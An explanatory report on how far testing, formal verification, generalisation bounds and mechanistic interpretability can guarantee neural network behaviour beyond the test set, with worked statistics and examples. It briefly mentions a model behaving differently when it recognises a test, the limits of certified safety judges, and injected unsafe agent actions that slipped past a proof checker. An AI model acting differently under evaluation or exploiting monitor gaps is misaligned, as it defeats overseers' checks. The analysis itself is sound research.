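# What interpretability tools can verify about neural network behaviour on inputs outside the test set

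## Testing, formal proof and interpretability: the background

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on a collection of examples. Developers then usually measure its performance on a test set of examples that they kept out of training. The results show how the network behaves on those examples and, under certain conditions, on other inputs of the same kind. Two fields of research use knowledge of the weights to try to draw conclusions about inputs the network has not been run on. In formal verification, researchers prove mathematical statements about every input in a defined set. Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse-engineer the computation that the weights carry out, partly in the hope of predicting what the network will do in new situations.

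### Networks as functions

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network is an ordinary mathematical function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. (A chatbot can still answer the same question differently on two occasions, because software around the network picks each word at random according to the probabilities that the network computes.) Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from a network with a single input x:

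f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The inner step, 2x + 1, is affine, meaning that it multiplies the input by a constant and adds another constant. The outer step, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Several affine steps in a row are equivalent to a single affine step, but with ReLUs between them, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy.

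Practical networks have many layers in sequence, each containing many such units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each class. If every step is affine or a ReLU, the whole function is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the network follows a single affine formula inside each one. The example above has two regions, which meet at x = −1/2.

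Language models use a larger design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers made up mainly of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other positions available to it and mixes in information from them accordingly. Feed-forward blocks, which resemble the small networks just described, then process each position separately. Each head and block adds its result to a running vector at each position, and the final step converts the last vector into a probability for each possible next token. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. A transformer is therefore not piecewise linear, which makes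 exact reasoning about it harder.

### What a clean test run supports

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from an assumed probability distribution over inputs, and the network handles all n correctly. Its true failure rate p on that distribution may still be above zero. A network with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

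Statisticians call this the rule of three. It has a long history in medicine. Drug-safety staff use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For a neural network, 10,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Tests of AI safety are often much smaller. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses all of them could still comply with about 0.57% of such requests, or one in 175.

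The n in the formula is the number of independent draws, but published test counts often measure something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results at or near zero. An OpenAI figure concerned repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each. Neither number can simply replace n. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule is worse, because readers cannot tell whether there were exactly zero failures.

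Even when the test inputs are sampled properly, the bound is useful only if later inputs come from the same distribution and failures are common enough for a sample of feasible size to include some.

Image classifiers show how the assumption of a constant distribution can fail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions classifiers that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. In a collection of anglers' photographs the fingers are a good clue, and a network that relies on them will score well on a test set from the same collection. For that network, a photograph of a fish in a river, with no fingers in it, is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the distribution behind the training and test data rarely or never produces. The 3/n bound does not cover such inputs, however large n was.

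Sometimes the shift is much harder to see. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording harmful queries while keeping their meaning changed the probability of a harmful answer, and concludes that an estimate for one query is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in general. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently in the two.

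More refined statistics still rely on this assumption. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of meeting a type of failure not yet seen in testing. The paper checks the bound by drawing 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed population of 4,961, and repeating this 1,000 times. The full population gives the true value to compare with the bound, but no one has a complete list of a deployed model's future users.

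Rare failures cause trouble even when the distribution stays put. Consider a network with three ReLUs:

g(x) = 100,000 × [max(0, x − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x − 0.50001) + max(0, x − 0.50002)]

The network's output is zero everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.50002, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If any output above zero is a failure and inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the failure rate is 0.002%. Somebody who reads the weights can find the spike in a minute, but a test with 10,000 random inputs will miss it about 82% of the time. Over 100 million uses, the network will fail about 2,000 times. The rule of three still gives a correct upper bound, since 0.002% is below 0.03%, but it would give the same bound for a network that never fails.

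Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean run gives testers little information about rare harms. The calculation compares a given harm rate with one half as high. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on 520 prompts multiplies its odds by 0.77, which is barely evidence. Even a clean run on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, but the derivation is short and anyone can check it. Kaur also defends benchmarks where harm is common, because at a rate of 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds.

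*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. Specialised methods can estimate the probability of some of these failures with less compute than plain sampling.

### Formal verification

Formally verifying a program means proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Albarghouthi traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction and then combined them.

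The same style of argument works on a network. For the earlier example f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), we can prove that the output lies between 1 and 3 for every x between 0 and 1. For such x, the affine step gives a number between 1 and 3, and the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. It also needs no assumption about which inputs are likely, so it still holds if the distribution changes, as long as the new inputs stay between 0 and 1.

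This motivated early work in the field. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) notes that many applications have an essentially infinite number of possible inputs, so experiments cannot check them all.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem in its usual general form. The user supplies a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. The verifier, the software that searches for a proof, checks whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. Such an input is a counterexample to the claim that the network is safe on that set of inputs, and the claim is true if there are none. When the network and conditions are piecewise linear, algorithms can determine exactly whether a counterexample exists. Verifiers often save time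 by instead computing a set that contains every possible output and may contain others, so they can fail to prove some true claims.

A property can be formally proved only if it can be stated mathematically. There is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat correctly, so verification researchers work with narrower properties, most often that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer.

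Size is the other limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest between verifiers, still describes neural network verification as an open problem. One long-standing set of contest problems concerns an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have five inputs and 13,000 parameters (weights and other trained constants). The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The claims about it concern small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel, and fewer than half of the competing teams voted to include it in the main track. Transformers are particularly difficult to verify. One set of problems tests whether small changes to an image can alter a transformer's classification of it. The two transformers in this set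 have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their proposers expected verification to be hard and deliberately made them shallow and narrow.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually begin with a trained network and no specification, and try to explain how the network works. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. The mechanisms can be surprising, and a test score does not show what they are. For example, researchers who took apart a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers by waves.

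A network's activations are the numbers that its units produce on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as that a text is in French, although the field has no agreed formal definition. Single units tend to respond to several unrelated features. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, provided that only a few features are active at a time.

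A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network used to recover those directions. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features while keeping most of the list at zero on any one input. A transcoder has the same design but learns to produce the activations of the next layer, so it imitates a step of the computation as well as describing its starting point. Both serve as replacement networks, more readable stand-ins for part of a model, but substituting them can make the model perform worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million candidate features into GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. The model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

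Researchers can find out what a component does by replacing its activity with zero, or with another fixed or resampled value, and seeing how the output changes. This is called ablation. In a related technique, they copy a component's activations from one run into another. If they copy activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a prompt about the capital of France, and the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about the country.

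A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. To find one, they choose a task and a set of examples, intervene on components one by one, and keep those that matter for the task. The result therefore depends on the examples, just as a test score does. Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit can match the full network well on average over a set of examples but badly on individual ones. Showing that the circuit also describes the network on other kinds of input requires separate evidence.

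### Attempts to combine the two

Understanding a network's mechanisms might make it practical to prove things about its behaviour. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes two extremes of proof. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes far too much computation for most networks. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation but is useless. Proofs between these extremes use structure in the weights, and the more structure they capture, the better the bound they reach for a given length. Researchers have written such proofs for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, but Sharkey and colleagues say this was very difficult and that verifying large, general systems is well beyond current methods.

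ARC doubts that proof will ever reach that far. A proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and each allowance loosens the bound. ARC proposes instead to make a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what has been identified so far. This gives up certainty in the hope of handling much larger networks.

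## Writing down the claim: which inputs, which property, which guarantee

Proving or estimating how a network behaves on unseen inputs requires first writing down an exact claim. The claim must specify the set of inputs, the property the outputs should have, and the strength of the guarantee.

### The inputs

Some classifiers are small enough to check completely. For example, a classifier might take a 5 × 5 grid of pixels, each black or white, and output a digit. One possible input is a standard 7, with a full top row and a diagonal stroke from the top right corner to the bottom left.

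The narrowest input set in common use is a ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance of one chosen input. If the distance is the number of pixels that differ, the ball of radius 3 around the standard 7 contains 1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 = 2,626 grids. For photographs, verification researchers often use a ball containing every image whose pixels each differ only slightly in brightness from the original's. A new photograph of the same object almost always lies outside that ball, so the claim does not cover it.

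A wider claim covers the whole domain. The small classifier has 2²⁵ possible inputs, about 33.6 million, and a laptop can run it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ such sequences, about 16.8 million, and four numbers was the longest sequence for which this kind of proof was feasible for the researchers. Text is much harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens.

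Another option is to choose an input distribution. If all 33.6 million grids are equally likely, nearly every sample is random speckle, and accuracy on speckle is little evidence of accuracy on handwriting. A claim about one distribution carries over to another if the two are close enough. If no input is more than c times as probable in use as in the assumed distribution, the failure rate in use is at most c times the assumed one. No such c exists if an input that occurs in use has zero probability under the assumed distribution.

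A claim about "whatever users send" can't be verified until a developer specifies a set or distribution of inputs. The developer can choose a set that certainly contains everything users might send, such as every string up to the maximum length, but then the claim is usually false or impossible to prove. The developer can instead treat past traffic as a sample of future traffic, but that assumption fails if users start sending different kinds of input, which some will deliberately try to do.

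### The property

For the ball around the 7, the property is that the score for 7 is higher than the score for every other digit. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, a simple rule gives the right answer for every input, so "correct" is completely defined.

Gross and colleagues write claims about average performance in a general form:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is an input, l is the right answer, M(t) is the network's output, f is a score for that output, and b is the bound to prove. E is the average over the input distribution. The score can be accuracy or any other formally specified measure. Bounds for language models often use log loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. Log loss can be computed exactly, without human judgement, but low log loss on ordinary text doesn't rule out harmful behaviour, such as helping a user commit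 a crime.

### The strength

The table gives five versions of the claim that the small classifier still classifies a damaged 7 as a 7, and each version differs in strength. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Strength | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | The classifier outputs 7 on every one of the 2,626 grids in the ball. | A single grid in the ball with a different answer. |
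| Average-case guarantee | If all 2,626 grids are equally likely, the classifier outputs 7 with probability at least 99%. | 27 grids with a different answer. The claim allows for 26. |
| Statement with a confidence level | A tester drew 300 grids from the ball at random, and the classifier read each as a 7. With 95% confidence, it misreads at most 1% of the ball. | A full count of 27 or more misread grids refutes the 1% figure. It does not refute the testing method, which allows for a wrong bound in up to 5% of tests. |
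| Heuristic estimate | From the weights, an analyst calculates that three flipped pixels seldom lower the score for 7 enough to change the answer, and estimates that the classifier misreads 0.2% of the grids, or about 5. | No single grid. A true count of 100 would show that the estimate was poor. If the analyst overlooked two weights that act together, that is a reason to revise it. |
| Empirical evidence | The classifier correctly read 50 untidy 7s that colleagues drew. | Only a mistake in the test record. A misread 51st drawing weakens the hope that other drawings resemble the first 50. |

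The top two rows are guarantees only if somebody supplies a proof. For this classifier, running all 2,626 grids is enough.

An average-case guarantee can allow many failures. The 151 transformers that Gross and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 99.92% over all possible sequences, which means about 13,000 wrong answers per network. That error rate may be acceptable if inputs are random, but an attacker who can choose the input needs to find only one that the network gets wrong.

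### Guarantees from a short description

A statement with a confidence level normally requires examples that the network did not train on, but the training examples can be enough if the network has a short description.

If a network is fixed before anyone sees the data, its error on n independent examples is unlikely to be far below its true error on the distribution they came from. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it is lower by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). This argument doesn't apply to a trained network's error on its training examples, because training searches through an enormous number of networks and keeps one that fits those examples well, perhaps by luck.

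The remedy is a statement that holds for all the candidate networks at once. Give each network a description in bits, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. If K is the length of a network's description, the sum of 2⁻ᴷ over all networks is then at most 1. Now allow each network a failure probability of d × 2⁻ᴷ. The probability that the statement fails for any of them is at most d. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to d × 2⁻ᴷ and solving for t gives the compression bound:

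true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the examples. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) states it in this form for any loss with a limited range.

Suppose K = 1 million bits, n = 10 million examples and d = 0.05. Then K ln 2 is about 693,000, ln(1/d) is about 3, and the square root comes to about 0.19. A network with a training error of 2% therefore has a true error of at most about 21%. Requiring more confidence barely changes the gap, since ln(1/d) is only about 14 even when d is one in a million. Increasing K has a much larger effect. A million weights stored at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, which raises the gap to 1.05. This bound is vacuous, a term that *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains as a trivial upper limit, such as an error rate above 100%.

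PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") generalise this argument. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a total probability of 1 over the candidate networks. The penalty then depends on how far the result of training departs from this initial distribution. If a network's initial probability is 2⁻ᴷ, the penalty is again K ln 2.

The description has to be complete enough to rebuild the network. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a fair summary of the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, but its length cannot serve as K because it does not determine their weights. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat conciseness as one reason to prefer one interpretability explanation over another, which is much weaker than a bound.

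Interpretability can still provide a shorter description if the bound also accounts for what the description leaves out. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the error of a stand-in that uses at most P concepts from a list of m. The term P ln(em/P), where e is about 2.718, replaces K ln 2. For 1,000 concepts from a list of 100,000, it is about 5,600, less than a hundredth of the 693,000 in the example above. To cover the original model, the bound adds the loss from using the stand-in and an allowance for concepts outside the pool. If the stand-in is poor, these additions can easily exceed the reduction in the bound from the shorter description.

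A test on held-out data usually gives a tighter bound. For a network fixed before the test, the formula no longer includes K, and 10 million fresh examples would give a gap of 0.0004 instead of 0.19. Compression bounds are useful when labelled examples are too scarce to hold any back. They also help explain why networks with so many weights generalise at all.

### The newest bounds for language models

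*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. The bounds required compressing the models so heavily that they generated poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) extended non-vacuous bounds to Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 by treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This makes the sample size n far larger and allows milder compression.

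The resulting bounds are informative but loose. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) gives a typical example, measured in nats per token, a unit of log loss. The training loss is about 2, the gap is guaranteed to be at most about 1.8, and a model that guesses at random scores about 11.

Qiu and colleagues shorten the description by recording how a model learned instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate training samples, and a teacher model trained on real data picks one of them. The code records only these choices, which takes almost no bits where the two models agree. Anyone with the record can repeat the training and rebuild the student. For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the code needs about one bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues report the best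 bounds so far for pretrained models with a billion parameters, better even than those for a hypothetical method that stores each weight in 4 bits with no loss of performance.

Developers who only fine-tune a model can leave the original model out of the description if it was fixed independently of the fine-tuning data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a teacher in the ordinary way, then used it to train a student whose weights could change in only a few ways. The student's changes took up 14,796 times less space on average than the teacher's. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's.

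The work closest to AI safety concerns judges, language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) described the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter judge in as few as 80 bits. For 80 bits and 792 examples, the formula above gives a gap of about 0.2, roughly the same as for a million bits and 10 million examples. On their largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the guaranteed upper limits on the error rate ranged from 17% to 23%, so even the tightest allows a judge to get about one answer in six wrong. Standard fine-tuning on the same dataset took at least 0.8 million bits to describe, and all the resulting bounds were vacuous.

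None of these bounds covers a change of distribution. Zhu and colleagues write that theirs fail under domain shift unless labelled data from the new domain are available. A new system prompt for the monitored model invalidates the certificate for Lamb and colleagues' judges. Short descriptions do not solve this problem. The rule "look for an angler's fingers" is very short and would have an excellent bound on photographs of fish held by anglers, but it would fail on other pictures of fish.

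### The specification problem

The error rate that Lamb and colleagues bound measures disagreement with labels. Each prompt and answer in their data is labelled safe or unsafe, and the theorem assumes the labels are correct. Nobody can yet replace the labels with a formula, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the text doesn't contain that information.

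Even the property "the digit stays a 7" can be wrong for some inputs. Turning off the three leftmost pixels in the top row of the standard 7 leaves a slanted stroke with a short hook, which many people would read as a 1. This grid lies in the ball of radius 3, so the worst-case claim in the table requires the classifier to answer 7, and a valid proof of that claim would guarantee this mistake.

One response is to prove only properties that have exact definitions. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a preprint from the company Ascendr, Koomullil (2026) attempts only computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. Semantic verification would establish, for example, that a diagnosis is correct. In one experiment, software agents could act on files only after a proof checker had confirmed that each action met written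 conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected by the experimenter, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The attacks that got through exposed gaps in the written conditions, which proof checking could not have closed.

Other researchers also want to formalise an AI system's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

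For an insulin pump, the world model would predict blood sugar from doses and meals, and the specification would limit the probability that blood sugar falls too low. This defines "harmful" as a region in the model of the patient, so the proof can refer to it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the main alternatives, including testing, cannot give enough assurance for systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

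*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, goes further and argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without them already is. To show a role for interpretability, the speaker gives what he or she calls a toy example, in which software studies a network that has learned to add numbers and writes a Python program for the same algorithm. A formal tool, Dafny, then proves that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers the network only if someone also proves that the network and the program agree on every input. Where such a program exists, users could avoid this problem by running it in place of the network. The example also relies on addition having a ready-made specification.

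Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proof works on fully specified rules and symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these obstacles for decades. Another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about proposals that depend on a model of biology, comparing them to a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

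Supporters of formal methods concede that engineers seldom use them today, but expect this to change because attackers will become more powerful and AI systems will become much better at mathematics. Better AI provers would be a good answer to complaints about the labour of writing proofs, but not to the objection about biology, because their proofs would still need true premises.

A world model need not be complete. If an engineer does not know how strongly patients react to insulin, the model can allow for the whole plausible range, though a wide enough range rules out every useful dose. This approach seems workable for a device with a narrow purpose and a well-studied environment. No one has produced a world model that could be used to prove a general chatbot is not harmful. Even chip designers, who have exact specifications, often reserve formal proof for smaller parts of a design and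 test the rest with randomised simulations.

### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

- Which network does it cover? The bound from Finzi and colleagues applies to a compressed copy with slightly altered probabilities, and the one from Qiu and colleagues applies to the student. Proofs about exact real numbers also need an extra step to cover the rounded arithmetic that computers use.
- Who chooses the inputs? If an opponent can, an average over a distribution is the wrong kind of claim.
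- Is there an input for which the specification demands a bad answer? It is worth searching for one by hand, especially near the edge of the input set.
- How well would a trivial method do? Zhu and colleagues compare their bounds with random guessing and with the original model. A guarantee of 90% accuracy is worthless if 95% of the inputs have the same right answer.
- What did the developers fix before they saw the data? Lamb and colleagues require a base model that does not depend on the examples used for the certificate. If its makers had already trained it on the same public dataset, the bound would not hold.
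- Which changes cancel the guarantee, and who would notice them? A new system prompt is easy to record, but a gradual change in what users ask is not.
- What observation would prove the claim wrong? If its authors cannot name one, they have not finished writing it down.

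## How neural networks differ from programs and automata

An exact claim about a network still has to be proved. Most proof techniques come from work on computer programs, digital circuits and automata, and they rely on features that trained networks lack.

### What makes programs, circuits and automata tractable

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state after each symbol. An automaton with two states can track whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s, and accept the string if the number is even. A second automaton could use six states to count the 1s in steps of six, and accept if the count stands at 0, 2 or 4. To prove that the two always agree, we check every pair of states they can reach by reading the same string. There are at most 12 such pairs, and if none combines "accept" with "reject", the automata agree on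 every string of every length.

Programs can have too many states to list, so programmers reason about them using loop invariants. For example, a program can add up a list by starting with a total of 0 and adding one number on each pass through a loop. The invariant is that after i passes, the total equals the sum of the first i numbers. This holds before the first pass, and each pass preserves it, so it holds at the end for lists of any length.

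Large programs also consist of modules with contracts. The contract for a search function might require a sorted list and state that the function returns the position of the wanted item. A proof about the rest of the program relies only on this contract, so a programmer can rewrite the function without redoing that proof.

In a Boolean circuit, every wire carries 0 or 1, and each gate depends only on the wires that feed it. An engineer can trace back from one output and discard every gate with no path to it, because those gates cannot affect that output at all. Small physical disturbances do not build up, because a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1.

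### What a trained network lacks

Developers design the training process but, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Where specifications exist, they describe the network as a whole, not what any layer or hidden unit is for. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for which engineers wrote nine properties. One is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

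An interpretability researcher can propose a contract after training, such as "this head copies the previous token", but superposition makes such contracts hard to write. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, like single units, can perform several unrelated functions. A contract that describes only one of a head's functions does not constrain the others.

Trained networks also have few weights that are exactly zero. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Ten of its weights have size 1 and the other 990 have size 0.01. If the signs of the inputs are random and independent, the 990 small weights typically contribute about 0.3 in total, and "the unit depends on ten inputs" is a good summary. In the worst case they contribute 9.9, almost as much as the maximum of 10 from the large weights. A worst-case proof has to bound the contribution of every weight, and the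 slack this adds to the bound carries over into the next layer.

Neural networks have no obvious boundaries at which to divide them into modules. In a transformer, every component can use any part of the running vector that earlier components have built up. Hundreds or thousands of numbers pass from one layer to the next, and a contract at that point would have to cover everything the later layers do with those numbers.

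### From networks to automata and programs

One way around these difficulties is to translate the network into an object that has discrete states or readable instructions. Early work on this used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers, much as an automaton updates its state.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a 1980s algorithm that learns an automaton by querying whether particular strings belong to a language. They answered each query by running the network. To find mistakes in the proposed automaton, they divided the network's continuous state space into finitely many regions and compared the result with the automaton. Some disagreements exposed errors in the network, including short strings that it misclassified despite a perfect score on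 its test set. The method did not prove that the final automaton and the network agree on every string, and the experiments used small artificial languages.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes software for translating trained recurrent networks into Python programs. The software converted a network's state vectors into integers, built a finite-state machine from them and searched for a formula that reproduced the machine's behaviour. It produced a correct program for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. As with the addition program described earlier, a proof about such a program would not by itself apply to the network.

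Transformers need a different target language because they look back at all earlier tokens at once. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror attention heads and feed-forward blocks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) proves that every transformer of the GPT-2 type has an exactly equivalent program in the paper's dialect of RASP, if its layer normalisation is linear. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of the vector's spread, which changes with the input, but the proof assumes that a constant can replace this divisor. Trained models satisfy this assumption only approximately, if at all.

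The exact program has a variable for each path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a model with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers of four heads. Huang and colleagues then removed every part whose removal made little difference, which reduced both programs to three lines. The short program counts how often each character has occurred and uses the counts as scores.

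After pruning, the program may no longer match the model exactly. Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of random inputs, it makes the same predictions as the model at every position that counted in training. The program may therefore differ from the model on up to one input in ten, and the 90% figure comes from a sample. That sample is more demanding than an ordinary test set because it includes strings of up to 150 tokens, three times as long as those used in training.

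By this standard, decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model generalised to strings longer than those it was trained on, and for none of the three on which models could not. For formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), it worked for nine of the 14 on which the model generalised and none of the other three. Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence that models which do not generalise rely on heuristics with no short program. They concede that the method can also fail when a short program exists, for example because making layer normalisation linear changes the model's behaviour. A failed attempt therefore does not show whether a short program exists.

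One decompiled transformer recognises balanced brackets nested up to four deep. An automaton can do this with five states for the depths 0 to 4 and one for errors. The transformer computes what fraction of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It allows another opening bracket only if the number of openings minus the number of closings is less than four times the number of start markers. In a string of N symbols, one bracket changes these fractions by about 1/N, so the difference between a legal and an illegal string shrinks as the string grows. The automaton's states for depths 3 and 4 stay equally distinct at any length.

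The models in these experiments had at most four layers. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could express a whole language model, although such programs might express parts of one.

### A transformer as a weighted automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues proposed a translation with an explicit error bound in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. A weighted automaton gives each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. It computes this number by multiplying a starting vector, the matrix for each symbol in the string, in order, and a final vector. These products can represent a probability distribution over strings, and there are known algorithms for answering many questions about weighted automata.

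The construction starts from a transformer with one layer and a single attention head, which uses no information about token positions. If the last token produces a query vector q, and each token i produces a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, the head outputs

h = Σ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

This is a weighted average of the values. A recurrent network can compute it in a single pass by updating the running average and the logarithm of the running denominator at each token.

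The published argument for this step needs two corrections. First, its update rule already produces an average, but the output formula divides by the denominator again, as a calculation with two tokens shows, so the last division should be left out. Second, q comes from the last token, which the recurrent network has not yet read when it starts. In a one-layer model without positions, q depends only on which token comes last, so the recurrent network could keep a separate pair of quantities for each token in the vocabulary. That would not work for deeper models, where q depends on the whole text.

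The second step turns the recurrent network into an automaton. It uses a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for each possible beginning of a string and a column for each possible ending. The entry for beginning p and ending s is the model's output on the combined string ps. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce every row. By a classical theorem, a weighted automaton with r states can compute a function if and only if the function's table has rank at most r. For example, the table for counting a's has rank 2, because each entry is the number of a's in p plus the number in s, so two states are enough to count them.

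The full table is infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues keep only beginnings and endings of up to θ tokens. They approximate the table with one of rank r using singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the r strongest patterns, and compute the automaton's vectors and matrices from the result. This step uses only the model's outputs, which could come directly from the transformer, so the problems in the first step do not affect it.

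The guarantee has three parts:

- If the table has rank exactly r, the automaton matches the model on all strings of up to θ tokens.
- If the approximate table differs from the true one by at most η (measured by the largest singular value of the difference), the error on any such string is at most C × η. Agarwal and colleagues describe C as polynomial in θ, r and the size of the vocabulary, but do not give a formula for it.
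- Suppose the recurrent network is within ε of a target distribution over all strings, the automaton is within γ of the recurrent network on short strings, and longer strings have a total probability of at most δ. Then the automaton is within ε + γ + 2δ of the target, where each distance is a sum of absolute differences.

The third part appears to need a further assumption, because a small δ limits the target's weight on long strings but not the automaton's. An automaton fitted to short strings can still assign large weights to long ones.

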